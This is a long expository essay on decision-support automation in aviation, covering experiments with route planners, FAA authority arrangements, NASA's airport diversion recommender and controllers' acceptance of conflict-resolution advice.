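Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer display the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots have to look at the weather to choose between them. The MITRE guide similarly requires "operationally distinct" options, and a later NASA tool shows a diverting crew several ranked airports at once. Layton and colleagues also propose a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm. They accept that pilots might consider only the options on the screen and miss a better one.

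Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) describe an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow an airline's flights from the ground, in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*. They concluded that when a computer's recommendation appears early in a person's own evaluation of a problem, it can significantly influence how the person assesses the situation and judges the alternatives.

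This suggests that software should hold back its advice until people have formed their own view, but the pilots' results are only weak evidence for that. The pilots with constraints saw no recommendation until they asked for one, and they generally looked at the weather first. Even so, nine out of ten accepted the computer's route in Case 1, the same number as in the automatic group, and in Case 3 the two groups differed by one pilot. A short delay may do little good if the pilot has only glanced at the weather and still receives a finished route to approve.

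*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) describes a more thorough alternative, continuous support, in which the system helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight. In the usual design, the system makes a recommendation in an emergency, and pilots reason backwards from it. Continuous support makes no recommendations, to avoid biasing pilots, who should already have a view of the situation when something goes wrong. This could encourage the attention to the weather that helped the sketchers in Case 1. But the sketchers in Case 2 missed the wind even though they could see the weather too, so continuous support would still have to make the important facts hard to overlook. The designers don't rule out adding recommendations.

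### Directive, permission and exception

The pilots in the experiment had all the relevant data on two screens, but in the American air traffic system several people each have part of it. Dispatchers know what a delay or a longer route will cost the airline, and they share responsibility with the captain for each flight's safety. Controllers direct the aircraft in their own sector of airspace. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also employs traffic managers, who try to prevent too many aircraft from reaching the same sector at once.

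Smith, Billings and colleagues (1999), in *Alternative Architectures for Distributed Cooperative Problem-Solving in the National Airspace System*, compare three ways of dividing authority over a flight's planned route:

- Under control by directive, an FAA traffic manager tells the airline which route the flight can use.
- Under control by permission, the FAA assigns a default route, and the airline can ask for a different one.
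- Under control by exception, the airline files the route it wants, and the FAA intervenes only if there is a problem.

The traditional arrangement was directive, with traffic managers choosing the routes. They knew where the bottlenecks were but didn't know the airlines' costs, so they could easily pick the more expensive of two equally safe routes. In 1992 the FAA introduced a formal procedure for airlines to request routes. An airline sent its request to the FAA's national command centre, where a specialist checked the route with traffic managers in the regions it crossed. One airline made 15,279 requests in a year. The FAA approved 75% of them, saving an estimated 13.4 million pounds of fuel (about 6,100 tonnes).

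Under control by permission, traffic managers still made the final decision, but the airlines now told them which routes they preferred. Dispatchers, in turn, learned where and when bottlenecks usually occurred by seeing which of their requests succeeded. Some routes became so routine that the FAA marked them for automatic approval.

But both sides needed extra staff to handle the requests, and the airlines thought the FAA was sometimes too cautious. Smith, McCoy and Orasanu (2001), in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System*, describe a belief that traffic managers stuck to familiar routes out of habit, comfort or work pressure. Because the managers had the final say, they sometimes refused requests unnecessarily. If that belief was right, the problem resembles Woods's worry about people who can only accept or reject a machine's answer, except that here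 people were judging other people's proposals.

In 1995 the FAA moved to control by exception under its expanded National Route Program. Within certain limits, airlines could file the routes they preferred. Traffic managers watched for problems and could suspend the programme in part of the country, for example in severe weather, and controllers could still change a flight's route once it was in the air. The airlines gained authority over the plan, but their dispatchers still lacked the traffic managers' knowledge of bottlenecks. They also had less reason to talk to the traffic managers, because they no longer needed their approval.

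One dispatcher described filing routes under the new programme as "like shooting ducks in the dark". Another complained that there was no feedback and "nobody's getting smarter". A third gave the example of flights from Washington to Cincinnati, which his airline planned at 35,000 or 39,000 feet. Controllers regularly held them between 23,000 and 27,000 feet to keep them clear of crossing traffic, and didn't tell the airline beforehand.

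### How much fuel the airlines saved

To find out whether such complaints reflected a wider problem, Smith and colleagues collected five months of data from a major airline, which had filed 21,334 flights under the programme. The airline's software predicted that these flights would use 17.7 million pounds less fuel in total than they would on the FAA's preferred routes. But the software didn't account for controllers changing a route during a flight.

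The researchers grouped the flights by origin, destination, scheduled time and aircraft type, and found 267 regular services with at least twenty flights each. Of these, 94 (35%) routinely burned more fuel than predicted. At the researchers' significance threshold, chance would account for about 13 at most. About a fifth of the 94 exceeded their predictions by more than the saving expected from the new route. One service from Dallas–Fort Worth to southern California was supposed to save 759 pounds of fuel per flight. On average it burned 1,013 pounds more than predicted, which was 254 pounds more than the prediction for the FAA's route.

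This alone doesn't prove that the new division of authority was at fault. The fuel predictions might have been too low in general, in which case flights on the FAA's routes would also have used more fuel than predicted. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the predictions for the FAA's routes being unbiased.

Researchers looked more closely at flights from Los Angeles to Dallas–Fort Worth because that pair of cities had the most regular problems. In the summer of 1996, four students followed five scheduled departures on a display of air traffic. The airline often filed a route north of White Sands, restricted airspace in New Mexico. When too many aircraft were heading for the northwestern approach to Dallas, traffic managers moved some to the FAA's preferred route, which ran south of White Sands.

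The table's third and fourth columns give the share of flights that the airline filed on the northern route, split by whether they stayed on it. For the rest, the airline used the FAA's route from the start. The last two columns cover only the flights that the FAA moved off the northern route, and compare their fuel use with the prediction for the FAA's route.

| Scheduled departure (UTC) | Flights observed | Stayed on northern route | Moved to southern route | Predicted fuel use | Actual fuel use |
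|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 41 | 17% | 39% | 3.5% less | 0.4% more |
| 14:15 | 42 | 19% | 33% | 4.5% less | 0.3% more |
| 14:45 | 36 | 44% | 6% | 3.4% less | 1.9% more |
| 15:15 | 41 | 39% | 10% | 2.3% less | 0.1% more |
| 18:10 | 29 | 52% | 10% | 3.0% less | 2.7% more |

The first two departures reached Dallas in the noon rush. The airline filed 45 of those flights on the northern route, and the FAA moved 30 of them to other routes. For the three later departures, the FAA moved only 9 of 56. Only FAA staff knew about this pattern. With that knowledge, a dispatcher could have guessed which flights were likely to lose their route.

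The airline probably didn't lose money by filing the northern route, though. Suppose the seven 14:00 flights that stayed on that route saved the predicted 3.5%. The 23 flights filed on it would then have used about 0.8% less fuel on average than the FAA's route required, because the flights that were moved used so little extra fuel. That saving is far smaller than the software predicted. Smith and colleagues similarly judge that the programme's benefits probably exceeded its costs overall.

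Control by exception can also be awkward for the people who have to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked controllers, pilots and dispatchers to work through a proposed system that would give aircraft more freedom in their paths and have controllers manage only the exceptions. They found that this put controllers in a double bind, because it was difficult to intervene either early or late.

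### A flight trapped behind a storm

Separating authority from data can also be dangerous. Smith and colleagues describe a Boeing 727 flying from Dallas–Fort Worth to Miami while a line of thunderstorms lay across southern Florida. The dispatcher saw the danger and advised the captain to fly to the east coast and approach Miami ahead of the storm. The captain agreed, the first controller approved the change, and the aircraft turned east.

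The controller in the next sector then refused the new route because the east coast was too busy. He had no data on the weather farther south. The captain returned to the original route along the west coast and didn't tell the dispatcher, who was responsible for about thirty other flights and thought he had solved this flight's problem. By the time the aircraft got near Miami, the storm had closed the airport. The other airports it could use were either closed by thunderstorms or beyond them. Running low on fuel, the crew flew through the line of storms in severe turbulence and landed at Miami. Nobody was seriously hurt.

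The crew and the controller had the authority to change the route, but the dispatcher had the weather data they should have used. Everyone made a sensible decision given what they knew, but the dispatcher's good advice couldn't help once the route had changed without his knowledge.

### Moving data, moving authority or making people talk

Giving the crew the same weather map as the dispatcher would probably have prevented the Miami incident, but Smith and colleagues warn against applying this solution everywhere. If everyone who makes a decision receives all the data that might affect it, the job soon becomes too complicated for one person. A crew with its own weather map might also consult the dispatcher less often, and so lose a second opinion on its plans.

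Knowledge of regular bottlenecks is easier to share because it doesn't have to be delivered during the flight. A computer tool called POET compared the routes that airlines filed with the ones their aircraft flew. It showed that, over 21 flights, one morning service from Chicago to Atlanta used 20% more fuel than estimated, and that controllers made the aircraft circle before landing on 43% of those flights. An airline could use this to change its schedule or its fuel estimates. The same method would suit the noon rush at Dallas, where the problem recurred day after day, but it wouldn't have helped the flight to Miami.

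Moving the authority makes more sense when the important facts are known only at the last minute. On busy evenings, one high-altitude sector near New York filled up so quickly that traffic managers sometimes stopped departures for about 45 minutes. Under a new procedure, they could instead keep two to four short flights, to places such as Buffalo or Detroit, at 22,000 feet, below the congestion. They warned the airlines at least two hours ahead. Each airline could exempt particular flights and loaded the others with enough fuel for either altitude. Shortly before take-off, a traffic manager chose the altitude and asked the crew to agree.

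This arrangement is more careful than giving the decision back to the FAA, because the airline sets the constraints in advance, when it has time to consider its costs, and the traffic manager chooses within them when the state of the traffic is clear. The staff who designed the procedure expected it to prevent abrupt stops, but Smith and colleagues don't measure how many it prevented.

Requiring people to talk to each other changes neither who has the data nor who has the authority. Control by permission did this by requiring a request for every unusual route, which worked but took a lot of staff time. For cases like the Miami flight, Smith and colleagues consider software that would alert a dispatcher whenever a flight departed significantly from its plan, so that the dispatcher would need to talk to the crew only when something had changed. But dispatchers might come to over-rely on the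 absence of an alert and stop checking for themselves, and software is likely to be worse at detecting that a crew has failed to make a necessary change than at detecting a change the crew has made.

These remedies don't resolve conflicts of interest between airlines. A single flight crossing the departure routes of a busy airport can delay departures there by 10 to 15%. The airline that saves fuel may not be the one whose passengers wait, so showing its dispatcher the traffic data might not persuade them to change the route. Smith and colleagues argue that the FAA still has to act as a neutral referee in such cases, while restricting the airlines as little as possible. For instance, when bad weather limited landings at an airport, traffic managers used to hold particular flights on the ground. Now they give each airline a number of landing slots, and the airline decides which flights use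 them.

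## NASA's airport diversion recommender

When a crew can't land where it planned to, someone has to find another airport quickly, and a dispatcher following thirty flights has little time to search. NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a research prototype from 2013 to 2017, finds and ranks alternatives. In a study reported in 2017, operators could see the reasons for the ranking and adjust it. They preferred this version and felt more confident in the diversions they chose, but they took longer to choose them. The study didn't establish whether their choices were better.

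### How the planner ranks airports

The planner grew out of an earlier NASA program, the Emergency Landing Planner, which helped the crews of damaged or burning aircraft. *Developing a General Framework for Human Autonomy Teaming* (Lachter, Brandt and Shively, 2017) describes how it worked. In less than ten seconds, it considered every runway within 150 miles, treated storms and high ground as obstacles, searched for paths to each runway, estimated the risk of each path and displayed the results in order. In a 2010 experiment with five teams of pilots, those who had the program made much faster and somewhat better decisions in bad weather.

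The program estimated risk by multiplying probabilities. If a runway scores 0.9 for its length, 0.9 for its surface, 0.6 for the crosswind and 1 for everything else, its overall score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 0.49. One low score can therefore make the overall score low, even when the others are high.

The newer planner was for ground operators. NASA was studying whether an airliner could fly with one pilot instead of two if a ground operator helped in emergencies. Many of these emergencies, such as a sick passenger or a closed airport, don't involve a damaged aircraft, so the planner had to consider medical care, maintenance and passengers' connections as well as safety.

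In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues list the recommender's data sources, which include airport weather broadcasts, storm radar, forecasts of turbulence and ice, and the position and condition of the aircraft. The recommender also has data on terrain, runways and landing approaches. From these it estimates the risk of flying to each available runway within 200 nautical miles. It then scores the runways on other factors, such as fuel, distance and facilities, combines the scores into a total and ranks the options.

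Early users found the ranking useful but hard to interpret. Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, in *Human-Automation Teaming*, quote one who was "not always sure what the tool was prioritizing: weather, distance, or time" and so relied more on personal judgement. This operator could reject the planner's advice but had trouble telling when to.

### What operators could see and what they could change

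Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, in *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, based a new version on three tenets:

- Transparency means that the automation gives its reasons in terms that match how operators think about the problem.
- Bi-directional communication means that the person and the automation can each convey goals and reasons to the other.
- An operator-directed interface means that the operator determines how to divide the tasks, depending on the situation.

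The main example is a medical emergency. The operator selects it from a menu of 13 "plays", prepared plans that divide the work between the person and the automation. This starts the planner with preset weights for that kind of emergency. The distance from the airport to medical care and the time to reach the airport count for more than the other factors. The planner recommends Cheyenne, which has a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is farther from the airport.

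In the version without the teaming features, the operator sees a ranked list with Cheyenne at the top. In the teaming version, she also sees a table of the factors for each airport and their weights. The table gives real quantities, such as nautical miles, instead of the planner's earlier scores, which pilots had found misleading. Real quantities also let the operator apply knowledge that the planner lacks. For example, if she knows that the road to the trauma centre is closed, she can distrust the listed distance of three nautical miles.

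She can also change the weights by moving sliders and running the query again. If she thinks the passenger needs to be on the ground as soon as possible, she can give more weight to arrival time, and Denver may move to the top. If a slight change in the weights puts Denver first, she learns that Cheyenne had scored only slightly higher.

| | Without teaming features | With teaming features |
|---|---|---|
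| See a ranked list of airports | Yes | Yes |
| See the factors in real units, and their weights | No | Yes |
| Look at airports lower on the list or not on it | Yes | Yes |
| Choose any airport | Yes | Yes |
| Change the weights and run the query again | No | Yes |
| Checklist for the emergency | On paper | On screen, with some automated steps |

The sliders let operators steer the ranking but gave them no extra authority over the final choice. In both versions, operators could choose any airport, agree it with the pilot and send the new route to the aircraft, and the pilot would then ask air traffic control for approval. Brandt and colleagues describe steering the ranking as negotiating with the system, but that overstates it, since the planner cannot object to a bad set of weights.

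Sometimes it is easier to choose the airport directly. The sick passenger needs the shortest total time to treatment, including the flight and the ambulance ride. No single slider represents that total, but an operator who can see the arrival time and the distance to the trauma centre can estimate it herself.

### Six operators and two scenarios

Brandt and colleagues tested the planner with four dispatchers and two airline pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant worked through two 50-minute scenarios, one with the teaming features and one without. Half of them had the features in the first scenario. In each scenario, they followed up to 30 simulated aircraft at a time and handled about six diversions, for reasons such as bad weather, an open cargo door or a critically ill passenger.

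After each scenario, participants rated their agreement or confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. The last column of the table shows how often a difference at least as large as the one observed would appear by chance if the versions had no effect on the ratings.

| Average rating | Without teaming features | With teaming features | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 6.33 | 7.83 | 1% |
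| Confidence that the planner's recommendations were appropriate | 5.33 | 6.67 | 17% |
| The planner's recommendations were acceptable | 5.33 | 6.67 | 12% |
| Would rely on a recommendation without hesitation | 5.17 | 5.67 | 41% |
| Would rely on the planner for a very hard, urgent task | 7.33 | 8.00 | 24% |

All five differences favour the teaming version, but only the first is statistically significant. With six participants, the study could reliably detect only large and consistent effects, so the other results don't show that the features made no difference. The first result is unlikely to be due to luck, even allowing for the other comparisons. But it concerns how people felt about their choices, and a well-presented table could make people more confident even in a poor choice.

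All the participants preferred the teaming version. They rated the weights 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness in choosing a diversion and the table 7.67 for helpfulness. They were still reluctant to let the planner make diversion decisions for them. Lachter and colleagues add that some participants didn't always understand the goal of a play, and that the system had only a "limited ability to suggest alternatives".

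### Longer decisions and lighter work

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, by Strybel, Keeler and colleagues, reports what the same six people did during the scenarios. Cameras on the displays recorded where they looked. The figures are averages, in seconds, for each flight plan change.

| | Without teaming features | With teaming features | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
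| Total time | 63.7 | 101.2 | 3% |
| Looking at the planner's list or table | 27.5 | 53.6 | 1% |
| Looking at the traffic map | 20.7 | 38.0 | 10% |
| Looking at other displays | 15.5 | 9.6 | 6% |

The teaming features added about 37 seconds to each change. That delay matters little in a weather diversion, but it could matter with a fire on board. The operators didn't seem to find the work harder. Lachter and colleagues report an average workload of 1.7 out of 5 with the features and 2.3 without them, although a difference that large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the extra time led to better diversions, but this can't be determined from their data.

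Five of the six operators used the sliders to change the weight on distance when there was a fire in a lavatory, presumably to favour nearer airports. Only two changed any weights for bad weather at the destination, one did for a fire in a wheel well, and one did for the medical emergency. When nearly everyone makes the same correction, the preset weights are probably wrong, and NASA could fix them for everybody. The sliders are more useful where operators have different reasons for changing the weights.

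### Seeing and steering arrived together

The main weakness of the study is that the teaming version added visibility and control at the same time, along with an electronic checklist, so the ratings can't show whether visibility or control made people more confident. One participant liked both seeing the planner's reasons and having "control to change weights".

The version without the teaming features also showed some information about the airport, but accounts differ on how much. Brandt and colleagues say that both versions opened a window on the map with the airport's weather broadcast, runway information, a rating of the path and some reasons for the recommendation. Strybel and colleagues say that without the teaming features the window contained only the weather broadcast. If Brandt and colleagues are right, the study compared some explanation with more explanation, which would make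 any benefit of visibility harder to detect.

Reading the table may account for roughly half of the extra time that operators spent on the planner in the teaming version. In emergencies where they left the sliders alone, they still looked at the planner for 41.9 seconds, compared with 27.5 seconds in the other version. This evidence is weak because those emergencies may have been simpler.

A better test would include a version that shows the table and the weights but doesn't let users change the weights. A version with control but no visibility would be harder to build because a slider's position shows the weight it sets.

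Battiste and colleagues describe a follow-up in which twelve airline pilots used the tools in a cockpit simulator, each flying three scenarios with the teaming features and three without. The pilots again preferred the features, but their ratings of workload, trust and situational awareness didn't differ between the versions. Here too, the features added visibility and control together.

### When only the explanation changes

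Sadler and colleagues had already tested visibility separately, in 2016. Twelve airline pilots acted as ground operators and used the planner to find airports for six aircraft in each of six scenarios, under time pressure. They could choose any runway throughout, and they could always look up the data behind a recommendation. Only the explanation varied:

- The basic display named the recommended airport and runway, with facts such as the runway's length and distance.
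- A second display added the probability of landing successfully at the first attempt.
- A third display also gave reasons, such as conditions on the approach.

The pilots trusted the planner most with the third display and least with the first. They checked its advice more often with the basic display, looking up the underlying weather or approach charts for 62–65% of recommendations, compared with 28–44% for the other two displays.

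The display affected how often pilots looked at other airports only when the recommended landing was low-risk. In those cases, they looked 74% of the time with the basic display and 37–38% with the fuller ones. When even the best landing was risky, they looked about three-quarters of the time with every display. They seem to have believed the planner's risk estimate without believing that it had found the best airport.

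This is a sensible way to divide one's attention among six aircraft. But it also means that pilots can rely on information about one option instead of searching for others, so better observability may lead to less exploring. This did not harm the pilots' decisions in this experiment, because the recommended option always had the lowest risk according to the planner's own calculations. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the planner were wrong, as the route-planning computer was in Layton and colleagues' third case. A later NASA experiment did include poor recommendations, though its main purpose was to test whether an apology from the planner would restore trust. *Tech Activity Update US (NASA) HAT-MAPP* (Shively, 2017) described that experiment while it was still running.

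Sadler and colleagues write in their summary that agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was high throughout, at 73–95%, which left little room for improvement. None of the displays let pilots change the planner's priorities, although two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand had asked for adjustable weights.

### An airport that no weights can put first

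Operators in Brandt and colleagues' study could choose any airport, so they never depended on the sliders. An invented example shows why the sliders alone might not give operators enough authority.

Suppose a planner scores three airports from 0 to 10 on nearness and medical care. Airport A is very near but has no hospital, so it scores (10, 0). Airport C has an excellent hospital but is far away, so it scores (0, 10). Airport B is moderately good on both and scores (4, 4). The operator gives nearness a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and medical care gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The planner multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results:

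- A scores 10w.
- B scores 4w + 4(1 − w), which is always 4.
- C scores 10(1 − w).

| Weight on nearness | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 10 | C |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 4 | 7.5 | C |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | A and C tie |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 4 | 2.5 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 0 | A |

A scores at least 5 when w is at least one half, and C scores at least 5 when w is at most one half. B always scores 4, so no weights can put it first. Yet B is a reasonable compromise, and neither of the other airports beats it on both criteria. It may be the best choice for a patient who needs to land fairly soon and also needs a hospital.

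An operator who could see the whole list could pick B. If she controlled only the weights and the planner always used the top airport, she could never get B, even if she saw it and preferred it. Here, choosing from the list gives her more power than setting the weights, even though the weights can change the order of the whole list.

The result depends on the formula. If the planner multiplied the two scores, A and C would get 0 and B would get 16. The Emergency Landing Planner multiplied its probabilities, which penalises an option that is very poor in one respect. Brandt and colleagues say the newer planner combines its scores into a total but don't give the formula. An operator could therefore see every factor and weight and still not know whether a balanced airport could ever rank first.

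### Limits instead of weights

Constraints are another way to get B. If the operator could require a score of at least 3 on both criteria, B would be the only airport left.

*Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, a 2025 aerospace congress paper by Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz, describes a German prototype that takes this approach. Pilots can filter airports by crosswind, distance, fuel on arrival and the runway left after stopping. The assistant then ranks the airports on five factors with fixed, equal weights, by comparing each airport with an ideal option and a worst one. Without a filter, this method would rank B last. With equal weights on the two criteria in the example, B would score 0.4 and the other two airports 0.5.

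In one test scenario, the aircraft's rudder jams, so it can't safely land in a crosswind of more than 15 knots. A filter is a better tool here than a weight, because a weight would let a short distance to the airport compensate for a 20-knot crosswind, even though the landing would be unsafe however close the airport was.

Fourteen pilots evaluated the prototype in two emergency scenarios and rated most of its features favourably. Thirteen said the filter for airports suited to their airline didn't cover the airline's operational needs, and their suggestions included filters for maintenance and medical care. The pilots were less keen on a view that compared airports with coloured bars, partly because the prototype scaled the bars against the largest value, which made them harder to interpret. This is consistent with the NASA team's decision to replace scores with real units. But the pilots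 took part by video call and couldn't operate the prototype themselves, and neither emergency was urgent, so the study provides little evidence of how well they would use the filters in a cockpit.

HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018) proposes a system for rerouting airliners in which users set thresholds in advance for measures such as risk, delay and fuel. Depending on how the possible routes compared with the thresholds, the system would reroute the aircraft by itself, reroute it unless the operator objected, offer the operator a choice or leave the task to them. By 2024, some of NASA's researchers were working on an assistant for small drones in wildfire operations, which *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues, 2024) describes.

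The system would sort the options first by how much automation the thresholds allowed, then by the user's main criterion. If an option had to meet every threshold to qualify for automatic action, a balanced airport like B could come first, ahead of airports that were excellent in one respect and unacceptable in another. But the system could then divert the aircraft there without the operator's approval.

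## Conflict advice in air traffic control

An operator using NASA's planner could spend a minute and a half choosing an airport without losing many options, but an air traffic controller's options run out faster. In high-altitude airspace, two aircraft are in conflict if they will pass within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other unless someone changes their paths. The controller has to decide which aircraft to move and how while the two get closer together.

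Researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed a display that shows air traffic controllers their safe options. They and colleagues elsewhere have also tested what controllers do when a computer recommends one of those options.

### The Solution Space Diagram

When the controller clicks on an aircraft's symbol on the radar screen, the Solution Space Diagram appears around it. Each point represents an order she could give, with the heading shown by its direction from the centre and the speed by its distance. Coloured areas cover the combinations that would lead to a conflict, with red for the most imminent, and the blank areas are safe. To give an order, she drags the aircraft's velocity line into a blank area and presses Enter.

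Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, explains how the computer works out the coloured areas:

1. It draws a circle with a radius of 5 miles around the other aircraft.
2. From the aircraft under control, it draws the two lines that just touch this circle. They form a cone. If the controlled aircraft's motion relative to the other one points into the cone, it will enter the circle.
3. It shifts the cone by the other aircraft's velocity, which converts relative motion into the headings and speeds that a controller can order.
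4. It keeps only the part of the cone between the aircraft's lowest and highest speeds.

The computer repeats this for every other aircraft nearby. The method comes from robotics, where engineers call the shifted cone a velocity obstacle, according to *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025).

The cone's half-angle is arcsin(R/d), where R is the required separation and d is the distance to the other aircraft. This follows from a right-angled triangle in which d is the longest side and R is the side opposite the half-angle. *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations* (2008) gives the same formula. With R at 5 miles, the half-angle is about 5.7 degrees when the aircraft are 50 miles apart and 30 degrees at 10 miles.

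In an invented example, two aircraft are flying at 450 knots on paths that cross at right angles, and they will collide unless one changes course or speed. The controller turns one of them without changing its speed, and the other holds its course. Because the speeds are equal, a turn of 10 degrees changes the direction of the relative motion by only 5 degrees. The controller therefore has to turn the aircraft by twice the half-angle to resolve the conflict.

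| Distance apart (miles) | Half-angle of the cone | Smallest turn that avoids a conflict | Headings blocked, out of 360° | Time until the aircraft are too close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7° | 11° | 23° | 4 min 15 s |
| 30 | 9.6° | 19° | 38° | 2 min 21 s |
| 20 | 14.5° | 29° | 58° | 1 min 25 s |
| 10 | 30° | 60° | 120° | 28 s |

The geometry treats every turn as instant, so it overstates the options at 10 miles, where it shows two-thirds of the headings still open. An airliner at cruising speed normally turns a little over one degree a second, so a 60-degree turn takes almost a minute. The controller would have to move both aircraft or change an altitude, which the diagram doesn't cover.

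The diagram also assumes that the other aircraft will hold their courses and speeds. It doesn't rank the safe options, although controllers care about the wind, the rules of the air and how far an order takes an aircraft off its route. *Solution-Space-based ATC support for 4DT heterogeneous aircraft-mix control* describes a related pair of Delft displays that likewise calculate all the possible actions and leave every decision to the operator. The controller can therefore explore the whole set of options before she proposes anything, whereas the pilots who sketched their own routes in Layton and colleagues' experiment had to draw a route to find out what was wrong with it.

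Irish controllers who tried an early version found it too complicated. The researchers moved the diagram onto the radar screen, limited it to conflicts in the next eight minutes and reduced it to a ring showing only the headings available at the aircraft's current speed. An airliner at high altitude can change speed only slightly, so the ring leaves out few useful options. Controllers can scroll through the speeds to see them.

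### Refusing one's own solution

The diagram can also show an orange line pointing to a recommended safe heading. Controllers had rejected earlier systems that gave such advice, and one suspected reason was that the computer solved conflicts differently than they did. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn tested this in a project called MUFASA. No existing program solved conflicts exactly as the controllers did, so the researchers simulated one.

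In the experiment Westin describes, sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, first solved a series of conflicts by themselves with the diagram's help. About three weeks later they came back to try a supposedly automated adviser. Its recommendations were recordings from the first session. Half were the controller's own solutions, and half were a colleague's different but workable solutions to the same conflicts. The researchers had rotated the airspace and renamed the points around its edge, and none of the controllers reported recognising their own work.

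The controllers could accept a recommendation or refuse it and solve the conflict another way.

| Source of the recommendation | Accepted | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's own solution | 192 of 256 (75%) | 4.9 seconds |
| A colleague's solution | 145 of 256 (57%) | 5.9 seconds |

The controllers clearly preferred their own solutions, and a difference this consistent would rarely arise by chance. But they still refused them 64 times, or a quarter of the time. (TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a page about the follow-up project, puts the number at 61.)

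The amount of traffic made just as much difference. Controllers accepted 75% of recommendations in busy scenarios and 57% in quiet ones. Westin suggests that under time pressure they didn't evaluate the advice fully. The busy and quiet scenarios also contained different conflicts, so some of the recommendations in the busy ones may have been better. If Westin is right, people are least likely to refuse advice when they are busiest, which is when a designer would most like to rely on their power to refuse.

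The researchers also varied the adviser's formal authority. In one condition, nothing happened unless the controller approved the recommendation within 15 seconds. In the other, the computer carried it out after 15 seconds unless she refused. These are levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The researchers found no difference between them, because the controllers nearly always responded within a few seconds, so the default hardly ever applied. Westin concluded that such levels are of doubtful use for designing whole systems. The result is less informative about what happens when people run out of time.

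Every recommendation would have solved its conflict, so we can't judge a controller's decision just by whether they accepted the advice. The acceptance rates only measure how well the advice suited the controllers.

### Why controllers disagreed with themselves

Part of the explanation may be that the copies weren't perfect. The simulator could recommend an order to only one aircraft, so a controller who had originally moved both aircraft saw just the first half of her solution. The recommendation also came at a fixed time, not necessarily when she would have acted.

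Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, looked for other reasons. They gave fourteen Swedish controllers the same right-angled conflict four times, disguised each time, to see how consistent they were. Their consistency depended on how the researchers described a solution. Only three of the fourteen always turned the same aircraft to the right, but seven always sent one aircraft behind the other, whichever one they moved, and four always sent it in front. On at least one of the four descriptions the researchers tried, every controller was consistent at least three times out of four.

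So a controller can have a stable strategy and still vary the details. A computer that copies the details of a past solution may recommend something she wouldn't do today. This seems a more likely explanation for the refusals than a dislike of computers, although the follow-up couldn't determine which explanation is correct.

To test for a dislike of computers, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some recommendations came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers rated the "human" advice as slightly safer and closer to their own style, but they accepted 19 of the 20 recommendations regardless of the source. The acceptance rate overstates their agreement, because two controllers said they had accepted advice they didn't agree with. One explained that they "had no reason to distrust" the suggestions. Five people are too few to support a general conclusion,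 but their behaviour resembles the habit that worried Woods, of accepting everything the computer recommends.

The other nine participants were trainees, who compared the simplified ring with the full diagram. They accepted 14 of 18 recommendations based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. They said the full diagram made it much easier to understand the reason for a recommendation, though it was more cluttered. The full diagram didn't change how many recommendations they accepted.

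However, the full diagram may have changed how the trainees solved conflicts. They tended to use more speed changes with it, though three of them accounted for most of the difference. Westin points out that this matters for personalised advice, because the trainees had recorded their own solutions using the ring, and those solutions may no longer have matched what they wanted once they could see more options. The preferences a computer learns from a person's solutions can therefore partly reflect the display the person was using.

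### Personal advice and fuller explanations

A later European project, MAHALO, used machine learning instead of recordings, and varied the style of the advice and the amount of explanation. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, which sets out the project's reasoning, calls an AI "stupid" if it does "a strange thing" for no apparent reason, and "perfect" if it does "the right thing" for reasons the controller understands. But "the right thing" here means whatever matches the controller's style, and an unfamiliar solution might be better.

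Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, report the main experiment, in which 34 controllers took part. The researchers analysed data from 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, who were much more experienced than the Shannon group. Each first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Several weeks later, they supervised a program that handled the routine traffic and recommended a new heading whenever it found a conflict. There were three kinds of recommendation:

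- Personal advice copied the individual controller's usual solution.
- Group advice came from a neural network that had learned from many controllers' solutions.
- Optimised advice came from a program that ignored controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

Controllers saw each kind with one of three levels of explanation: only a line showing the new heading, the line with the Solution Space Diagram, or both with a sentence stating how far apart the aircraft would pass.

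The controllers also had more ways to respond than in MUFASA. They could accept the heading, adjust it by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Those in Sweden could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. A controller who thought a recommendation was nearly right could correct it, which Woods's users couldn't do.

Neither style of advice was better in every case. For one of the two conflicts that both groups saw, the table shows how much the controllers changed the distance at which the aircraft would pass. A small number means they left the advice nearly unchanged.

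| Average change, in miles | Personal | Group | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.62 | 1.52 | 0.54 |
| Sweden | 0.70 | 1.45 | 2.02 |

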